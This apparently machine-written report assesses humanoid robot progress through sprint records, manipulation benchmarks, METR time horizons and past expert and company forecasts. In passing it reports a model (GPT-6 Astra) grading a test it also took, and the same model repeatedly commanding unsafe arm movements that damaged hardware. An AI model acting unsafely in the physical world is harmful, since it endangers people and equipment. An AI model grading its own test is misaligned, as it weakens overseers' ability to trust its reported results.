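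Estimates of the ceiling tend to be too low. Fitted curves usually flatten "as early and as low" as the procedure allows, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods. For example, a logistic model published in July 2020 predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, and by September 2021 there had been at least ten times that many cases. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound in most cases. The best remedy they offer is knowledge from outside the data. The grip calculation provides such knowledge for the 100 metres, but it gives only a time that robots can't beat, not the time at which they will stop improving.

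### How a series of records can mislead

Early gains are often large because the starting point was poor. Tom's Hardware's *Humanoid robots shatter Usain Bolt's 100m record* contrasts the robots' 12-second improvement in a year with the nearly 100 years people took to cut a little over a second from their record. But the first human record, Donald Lippincott's 10.6 seconds in 1912, was only 11% slower than Bolt's, while the 2025 robot averaged less than half Bolt's speed. Some of the robots' gains also came from fixing faults, such as a slow response to the starting signal, and those gains can't be repeated.

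An error in the starting figure changes every later estimate. If it starts from the doubtful 12-second figure that Global Times gives for 2025, the same extrapolation gives about 6.2 seconds for 2027 instead of 3.5.

Designs and rules changed too. The 2025 Games involved a lot of remote control, while the 2026 sprinters had to run autonomously. Autonomy probably made the 2026 race harder, so the series may understate progress in control. But it overstates progress in general-purpose humanoids, because the winner apparently had no wrists or hands.

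A record is also the best of many attempts, so it tends to improve when more teams enter, even if the robots are no faster. The 2026 Games attracted 666 teams, 138% more than the year before, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026), which implies about 280 teams in 2025. If every team had entered the sprint, all their times followed the same bell curve and nobody had improved, the best of 666 would still beat the best of 280 by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. With a standard deviation of 2 seconds, that would be half a second, a small part of the actual improvement of almost 13 seconds. Choosing the best of many practice runs has a similar effect, and Honor's unofficial 9.32 seconds may be an example.

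Extra teams also bring more engineers and money, which produce real improvements but can't keep growing at the same rate. If the number of teams kept growing by 138% a year, there would be about 51,000 in 2031. If sprint times depend on rapid growth in effort, they will improve more slowly once that growth slows.

Competition organizers tend to choose tests that machines can do. The relay in Beijing had no baton, so the robots didn't need hands. If relay times fall quickly over the next few years, that will be further evidence about how fast robots can run, but not about whether they can pass a baton, which would be the hardest part of a human relay for robots.

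### Human records and reliability

There is no engineering reason for robot progress to change once a robot beats a human record. Bolt's 9.58-second 100 metres depended on his muscles, tendons and reactions, none of which limits a robot. Tiangong Ultra averaged 10.6 metres per second in both its 9.39-second 100-metre heat and its 1,500-metre race. Its times were 2% below the human record for 100 metres and 31% below the record for 1,500 metres, though the engineering was much the same. Human records may still affect progress indirectly, because beating one attracts publicity and investment.

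Faster times also don't show that robots are becoming more reliable, because a team needs only one good run to set a record. A robot that falls in half its runs has a 94% chance of finishing at least one run out of four, but only about one chance in a million of finishing twenty in a row. Speed can even reduce reliability, as it did for the Delft team's racing drones, which crashed more often with faster programs.

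In CNA's *Chinese humanoid robot sets new 100m sprint record at Beijing Games*, Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the 8.86-second run a significant milestone. But he considers it harder, and more useful, for a robot to stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles, and recover from mistakes and carry on working, abilities that a 100-metre time does not measure.

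### Success rates on fixed benchmarks

No measure of object handling is as simple as a 100-metre time. The closest equivalents are simulated benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers compare their robot control policies. The most widely used is LIBERO, in which a robot arm must follow written instructions. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported results on it, according to *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

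Scores on the LIBERO benchmark have almost no room left to improve. The best published success rates on its four parts range from 98.8% to 100%, whereas OpenVLA, a well-known model from 2024, scored only 53.7% on the part with the longest tasks. These high scores don't necessarily mean that robots have nearly mastered following instructions. Jiang and colleagues built a small model that couldn't read the instructions and instead recognised each task by its number, and it came within one percentage point of the best result on three of the four parts.

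The steps in the LIBERO series are unreliable too. Using the published scores, Jiang and colleagues could show statistical significance for only 19.8% of the claimed new records. The others may also be real, but most papers report too little detail to check.

CALVIN, another popular benchmark, has a different weakness. Its score is the average number of tasks a policy completes in a chain of five. One policy's score fell from 4.17 to 3.14 when the team moved the blocks to other positions within the range used in training. Two newer or less used benchmarks, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0, did better in the audit. The best result on RoboCasa is 79.2%, which leaves more room to measure progress.

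### Four months of language models moving arms

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured progress on physical robots by testing nine general-purpose AI models released between July and October 2026. The models directly chose the positions of two robot arms in six tasks, which included stacking bowls, putting a cap on a pen and standing up bottles. Each model had 20 tries per task, with at most 40 actions per try, and earned partial credit for completing part of a task.

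The best score doubled every 53.9 days on the fitted exponential, with a 95% confidence interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days. The highest score was already 48.4%, so at that rate it would reach the scale's maximum of 100% in about eight weeks. This exponential therefore has to end even sooner than the one for sprinting.

The rise is still notable. The weaker models often closed the gripper on nothing, while the stronger ones corrected errors in the arm's position. Leet and colleagues think most scores would rise if the models were allowed more actions, so 48.4% partly reflects that limit. However, in 180 attempts to stand up the bottles, the models got one bottle upright six times and never got two upright. GPT-6 Astra graded the test and was also one of the models tested, which might have introduced some bias.

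The same experiment provides two other series:

- The highest number of subtasks completed per hour rose from 12.4 to 54.4 in 57 days.
- The lowest model cost per subtask fell from $2.36 to $0.38 in 55 days.

Leet and colleagues call these trends exploratory, because the first has only four record-setting results and the second only three. If the cost kept halving every 23.2 days, as the fit implies, a subtask would cost less than a thousandth of a cent within a year.

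The speed and cost records also belong to different models. The fastest model costs $4.51 per subtask, or about $245 an hour at its usual pace. The cheapest costs about $5.50 an hour but completes only 14 subtasks an hour. These figures exclude the cost of the robot and the people supervising it. A better series would track the cost of a correctly finished job at a fixed speed.

Leet and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Astra outperformed all 40 published entries on a simulated version of the benchmark. But that study's team stopped its trials on physical arms after 33 runs because the model repeatedly commanded unsafe movements that damaged the hardware.

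### Task length

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress in software by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on more than 100 tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success against human time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that this horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2023 on a revised set of tasks.

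In 2025 METR compared AI time horizons, the lengths of tasks that AI systems can complete, across several domains. The horizons followed similar exponential trends but differed in length, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A long horizon in software therefore gives little indication of the horizon for folding laundry. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives an example from 2025. Models then had horizons of an hour or more on METR's tasks, but on a test of simple computer use, where people took a median of about 112 seconds per task, the best AI systems succeeded a little over 40% of the time, compared with about 73% for people.

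There are also reasons to expect slower growth for robots. Software agents can practise in environments that researchers copy thousands of times, reset at will and check automatically. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* argues that all the conditions behind the software trend are weaker for physical robots. The time a person needs for a task may also be a poor measure of its physical difficulty, since threading a needle takes seconds and carrying boxes can take all day. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's method, likewise argues that human time may not always be the best scale, and that there is no reason in principle why the trend should hold for longer tasks.

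A simpler measure is the number of steps in a job. *LADDER* (2026) tests robot policies on simulated jobs with one to ten subgoals. These are success rates for two of its systems:

| Subgoals | Low-level policy alone | GPT-Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| 2 | 28.1% | 87.0% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 48.8% |
| 7 | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 35.4% |

The two systems look about equally good on single steps. But the low-level policy falls below 50% success by the second subgoal, while GPT-Policy stays near 50% from five to seven subgoals. If the standard is 80% success, GPT-Policy manages only two subgoals. Repeating the test every year would give a useful series, but so far there is only one measurement, made in simulation.

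### Which series would forecast usefulness best?

The choice of unit affects what a trend seems to show. Success rates must eventually level off because they can't exceed 100%, a point *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes about AI models in general. Task length and orders of magnitude of reliability have no such limit. Suppose a robot's success rate rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. The second gain is a tenth of the first in percentage points, but each gain multiplies the average number of tasks between failures by ten.

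| Measure | Record so far | How good a guide to usefulness? |
|---|---|---|
| 100-metre time | Cassie in 2022, then yearly Games | Poor, because it leaves out stopping and hands |
| Success on LIBERO | Hundreds of results | Poor, because it is nearly full and has a shortcut |
| Score for models moving arms | July to October 2026 | Fair, but short and close to a ceiling |
| Model cost per subtask | Three record-setting results | Fair, if it included the robot and its supervisors |
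| Subgoals completed in a row | One round of simulated tests | Good, if repeated on physical robots |
| Working time between interventions | No long public series | Probably the best |

Working time between interventions is probably the best guide because it determines how many robots one person can look after. If each intervention takes two minutes, one person can handle at most ten robots that each need one every 20 minutes of work, or about 100 that each need one every 200 minutes. But a company could increase this time by slowing its robots down or giving them easier jobs, so the series would also need to include throughput and how varied the objects were. Variety matters especially because Rivière and Denain consider poor transfer to new objects and places, not low speed, the main bottleneck to wider use.

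No such series is public yet. Figure AI's parcel-sorting demonstrations come closest, but they used different robots, and the company published no count of interventions. *ManipulationNet* (2026) describes a project that aims to build a historical record of what robots can do with their hands, starting with a small set of standard tasks on physical robots. The project will need several years of results before anyone can fit a curve to them.

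## How have past forecasts turned out?

In 2016, machine-learning researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop worker about six years before a two-legged robot could outrun the fastest people. Instead, a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, while laundry robots still take about five times as long as a person, even on simple items. Tesla has missed its targets for useful humanoids. Rodney Brooks's sceptical predictions have been more accurate, partly because their wording makes them hard to get wrong.

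### Running and laundry in the expert surveys

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, from May and June 2016. It had 352 respondents, but each saw only some of the questions, so 28 people judged the running milestone and 30 judged the laundry milestone. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and published the date at which the average reached 50%. Even if the group were well calibrated, about half the milestones would therefore arrive after their published dates.

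The running milestone was for a two-legged robot to "beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets". Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening within 11.8 years, or by about March 2028. At the Beijing half-marathon in April 2026, Honor's autonomous robot averaged 7.0 metres per second, fast enough to cover 5 kilometres in 11:57, compared with Joshua Cheptegei's 2020 track record of 12:35 for 5,000 metres. The robot therefore met the milestone on speed almost two years before the 50% date.

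The robot's time was faster than the human record holder's, but the record holder was not in the race. People also had to help the robot up after it fell, though this happened near the end of the course, long after the first 5 kilometres.

The surveys ask when a task will be "feasible", which makes the date harder to determine. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. If Honor counts as such a laboratory, the race was feasible by April 2025, when the fastest humanoid took 2 hours and 40 minutes to run a half-marathon.

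For laundry, the standard was to fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Respondents expected robots to reach this in 5.6 years, or by about January 2022. Nearly five years later, no robot seems to have done so. Physical Intelligence's robots succeed with 95% of T-shirts and shorts, but they are far too slow. If a worker is allowed to lay each shirt in place, machines met the standard long ago, because commercial laundries have machines that then fold shirts faster than a person.

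The 2016 respondents were also too optimistic about LEGO. They predicted that within 8.4 years, or by late 2024, a robot without specialised hardware would be able to build any set from its instructions. Nobody seems to have demonstrated this.

### How the dates moved

Later surveys gave later dates for the handling milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, in which the median respondent expected the laundry milestone in ten years and the LEGO milestone in nine. In three years, the expected date for laundry had moved from 2022 to about 2029. Only 19 people answered the laundry question and 17 the LEGO one. At least one of the 19 gave zero years even for a 90% chance of folding laundry, apparently believing that machines could already do it.

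The median forecast was that robots would be able to assemble IKEA furniture within 5.5 years, or by about 2025. Whether that was right depends on what counts as assembly. In 2018, two industrial arms in Singapore put together the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes, using a program written for that chair. Epoch AI found in its review of manual work that robots are still far from assembling furniture they weren't trained on.

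AI Impacts' later surveys had many more respondents. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected about 250 estimates for each task. Respondents expected both the 5-kilometre race and laundry folding to become feasible by 2033. They expected a robot to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home by 2040. Of the 32 tasks also in the 2022 survey, 21 had their forecast dates move earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year earlier.

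The latest edition of the survey came out in September 2026. Its respondents see a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report. In 2016 that date was 2061. The 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024, four months before the first Beijing half-marathon, so they couldn't have taken any of the robot races in Beijing into account.

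The way a question is asked can change a forecast by more than the errors found so far, such as the two-year error over the 5-kilometre race. In 2023, respondents asked for the year matching a given probability put the all-task date 17 years away, while those asked for the probability in a given year put it 34 years away. Turning the answers into a date also takes several judgement calls about how to fit and combine them (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

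### Wang's sprint forecast

In spring 2026, Unitree's chief executive, Wang Xingxing, said that humanoids could run 100 metres in under 10 seconds by mid-year, Global Times reports. Unitree had just released a video of its H1 robot passing a speed-measuring device at 10.1 metres per second, with a caption warning that the reading might be inaccurate.

Jacobs notes in *This humanoid robot can almost run as fast as a human sprinter* that the reading of 10.1 metres per second was a peak. A robot that accelerated to that speed at 5 metres per second squared and then held it would take about 10.9 seconds to run 100 metres, so Wang was predicting almost another second of improvement within a few months.

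The first public run under 10 seconds seems to have been Tiangong Ultra's 9.39 seconds on 22 August. If "mid-2026" means the end of June, Wang's forecast was nearly eight weeks too early. It was still far closer than the trend before 2025, which pointed to about 20.5 seconds, but Wang had inside knowledge and was looking only months ahead. Strictly, a forecast that something "could" happen can't be wrong, and Unitree, which sells humanoids, gains from the publicity whether or not it happens.

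### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018, many of the form "no earlier than" a given year, and has scored them every year since. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, he declared two robotics predictions correct about 18 months early. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and that none would routinely carry packages from a vehicle into a house. He says he has seen no solid demonstration of even one of the care tasks.

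He had also predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. He says none has yet, and describes the homes in humanoid videos as film sets with wide, clear walkways. That description doesn't fit all household robots, since Physical Intelligence has tested its robots in real homes that were not in their training data. But making a bed in an unfamiliar home is a much narrower achievement than getting around any home despite its stairs and clutter.

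A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the stated date, so predicting "no earlier than 2100" for every item would have earned a perfect score so far. Brooks's predictions are more useful because many readers in 2018 considered his dates pessimistic. He admits that he has been too optimistic overall, since many of the events are further away than his dates suggest.

Brooks also judges his own results. He has a category for achievements that look like the predicted event but fall short of what people were promised. For example, he gives Waymo's driverless taxis only partial credit because people still help them remotely. This is reasonable, but another judge might score some items differently. None of his dated robotics predictions is about running speed, so they can't show whether he would have foreseen the sprint results.

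### Company targets

In July 2024 Elon Musk wrote that Tesla would have "genuinely useful" humanoid robots working inside the company in 2025, and he hoped to mass-produce them for other companies in 2026. In January 2025 he expected to build several thousand that year. A year later he told investors that the robot, Optimus, was still in research and development and was not doing significant work in Tesla's factories.

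Most other makers' targets are not yet due. Brett Adcock, founder of Figure AI, said in January 2025 that the company could ship 100,000 robots over the next four years. UBTech's target of 80% of human productivity by 2027 is more informative than a shipment target, because a company can ship robots that do little work.

The table gives survey dates as the point where respondents saw a 50% chance.

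| Forecast | Made | Date given | Outcome by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: two-legged robot beats the fastest runners over 5 km in a city | 2016 | Early 2028 | Met on speed in April 2026 |
| Survey: fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 2016 | Early 2022 | Not met |
| Survey: "physically assemble any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions" | 2016 | Late 2024 | Apparently not met |
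| Survey: assemble IKEA furniture | 2019 | About 2025 | Not met for unfamiliar models |
| Survey: install the wiring in a new home | 2023 | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Wang: a humanoid "could" run 100 m in under 10 s | Spring 2026 | Mid-2026 | Apparently met nearly eight weeks late |
| Brooks: laboratory robot gets around almost any US home | 2018 | Not before 2026 | Correct |
| Brooks: robot helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2018 | Not before 2028 | Very likely correct |
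| Brooks: robots deliver packages inside the front door | 2018 | Not before 2028 | Very likely correct |
| Brooks: "dexterous robot hands generally available" | 2018 | 2030 to 2040 | Not yet due |
| Musk: useful humanoids at work inside Tesla | 2024 | 2025 | Missed |
| Adcock: Figure AI ships 100,000 robots | 2025 | Early 2029 | Not yet due |
| UBTech: 80% of human productivity | By 2026 | 2027 | Not yet due |

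### Do the errors have a pattern?

In the surveys, experts' forecasts were too late for robots that run and too early for robots that handle objects. A plausible reason is that most people can fold a shirt easily but can't run at 7 metres per second, so folding looks like the easier problem.

The evidence for the pattern is thin, because it rests on one running milestone and three handling ones. Even if experts were well calibrated and the milestones were independent, all three handling milestones would be late one time in eight. They aren't independent, because similar groups of researchers made all three forecasts and probably shared a mistaken view of how hard it is to handle objects. Wang also erred in the other direction by expecting the sprint slightly too soon.

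The scoring date also biases the results. A forecast for 2028 can be scored in 2026 only if the event has already happened, so any that can be scored now will look too cautious. This applies to the running milestone. The three handling forecasts have passed their dates, so they can be scored whether or not the event happened. The evidence that experts were too optimistic about handling is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that they were too pessimistic about running.

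Respondents' backgrounds may also have affected their forecasts. The 2016 survey covered machine-learning researchers, few of whom had probably spent much time getting robots to handle clothing. Grace and colleagues cite another survey in which roboticists and AI experts gave similar dates for machines matching people at most jobs, 2065 and 2061 respectively, but the two groups could still disagree about specific tasks such as laundry.

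### Current forecasts for humanoid work

Brooks, the most specific of the sceptics, predicts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be near people unless someone invents new mechanical systems. He adds that dexterity could improve markedly and still be pathetic, which will make the first prediction hard to score.

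His case concerns touch, training data and safety. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a balancing robot may fall on someone when its power is cut. Makers can reduce the danger by building lighter robots, but these are too weak to support an elderly person, which is one of the main jobs makers propose for humanoids.

Brooks also criticizes humanoid makers in general, and he overstates some of their failings. He writes that their robots have done no practical work and run for minutes on a charge, but Figure AI's robot loaded parts at BMW for 11 months, and Boston Dynamics rates Atlas's battery life at four hours. His commercial interests lie mostly with wheeled robots, but he also built humanoids at MIT from 1992, and his former company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories.

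Some humanoid makers are cautious too, and their caution is more credible because they gain from high expectations. Brooks quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report from December 2025 in which Kaan Dogrusoz, head of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to Apple's failed Newton hand-held computer, a good idea that came before the technology was ready. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, said his company was still working out how to build a humanoid that does useful work.

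At the other extreme, Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who expects the robots to be in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots. *Rodney Brooks Has Been Right About Humanoid Hype for 40 Years*, a post on the blog Robots In Life, puts shipments so far at more than 15,000. To reach 13 million by the end of 2030, that total would have to double about every six months for five years, with nearly every robot going to an American home. Brooks writes that no technology has ever spread that fast, including home computers, mobile phones and the internet. Elsewhere in the scorecard, he notes that launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for a complex technology. At that rate, 15,000 robots would become about 75,000 in five years. Robot production can grow much faster than rocket launches, so 75,000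 may well be too low, but the household forecast still looks far too optimistic.

Goldman Sachs' forecast is much lower, though still optimistic. The bank expects the humanoid market to reach $38 billion by 2035, citing falling component costs and faster progress in AI. At $30,000 a robot, that would mean about 1.3 million sales a year worldwide. Goldman earns fees when technology companies raise money. Jensen Huang, who thinks the remaining problems are a few years from being solved, heads a company that sells the chips humanoids run on. One milestone in Musk's pay plan is the delivery of a million Tesla robots.

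The two sides may eventually disagree about what counts as a humanoid. Brooks expects successful models to have wheels instead of legs, and simple grippers or suction cups instead of five-fingered hands. He also expects their makers to keep calling them humanoids. If a million such machines were working in warehouses by 2035, Goldman's forecast could be counted as correct even though none of them walked or had fingers.
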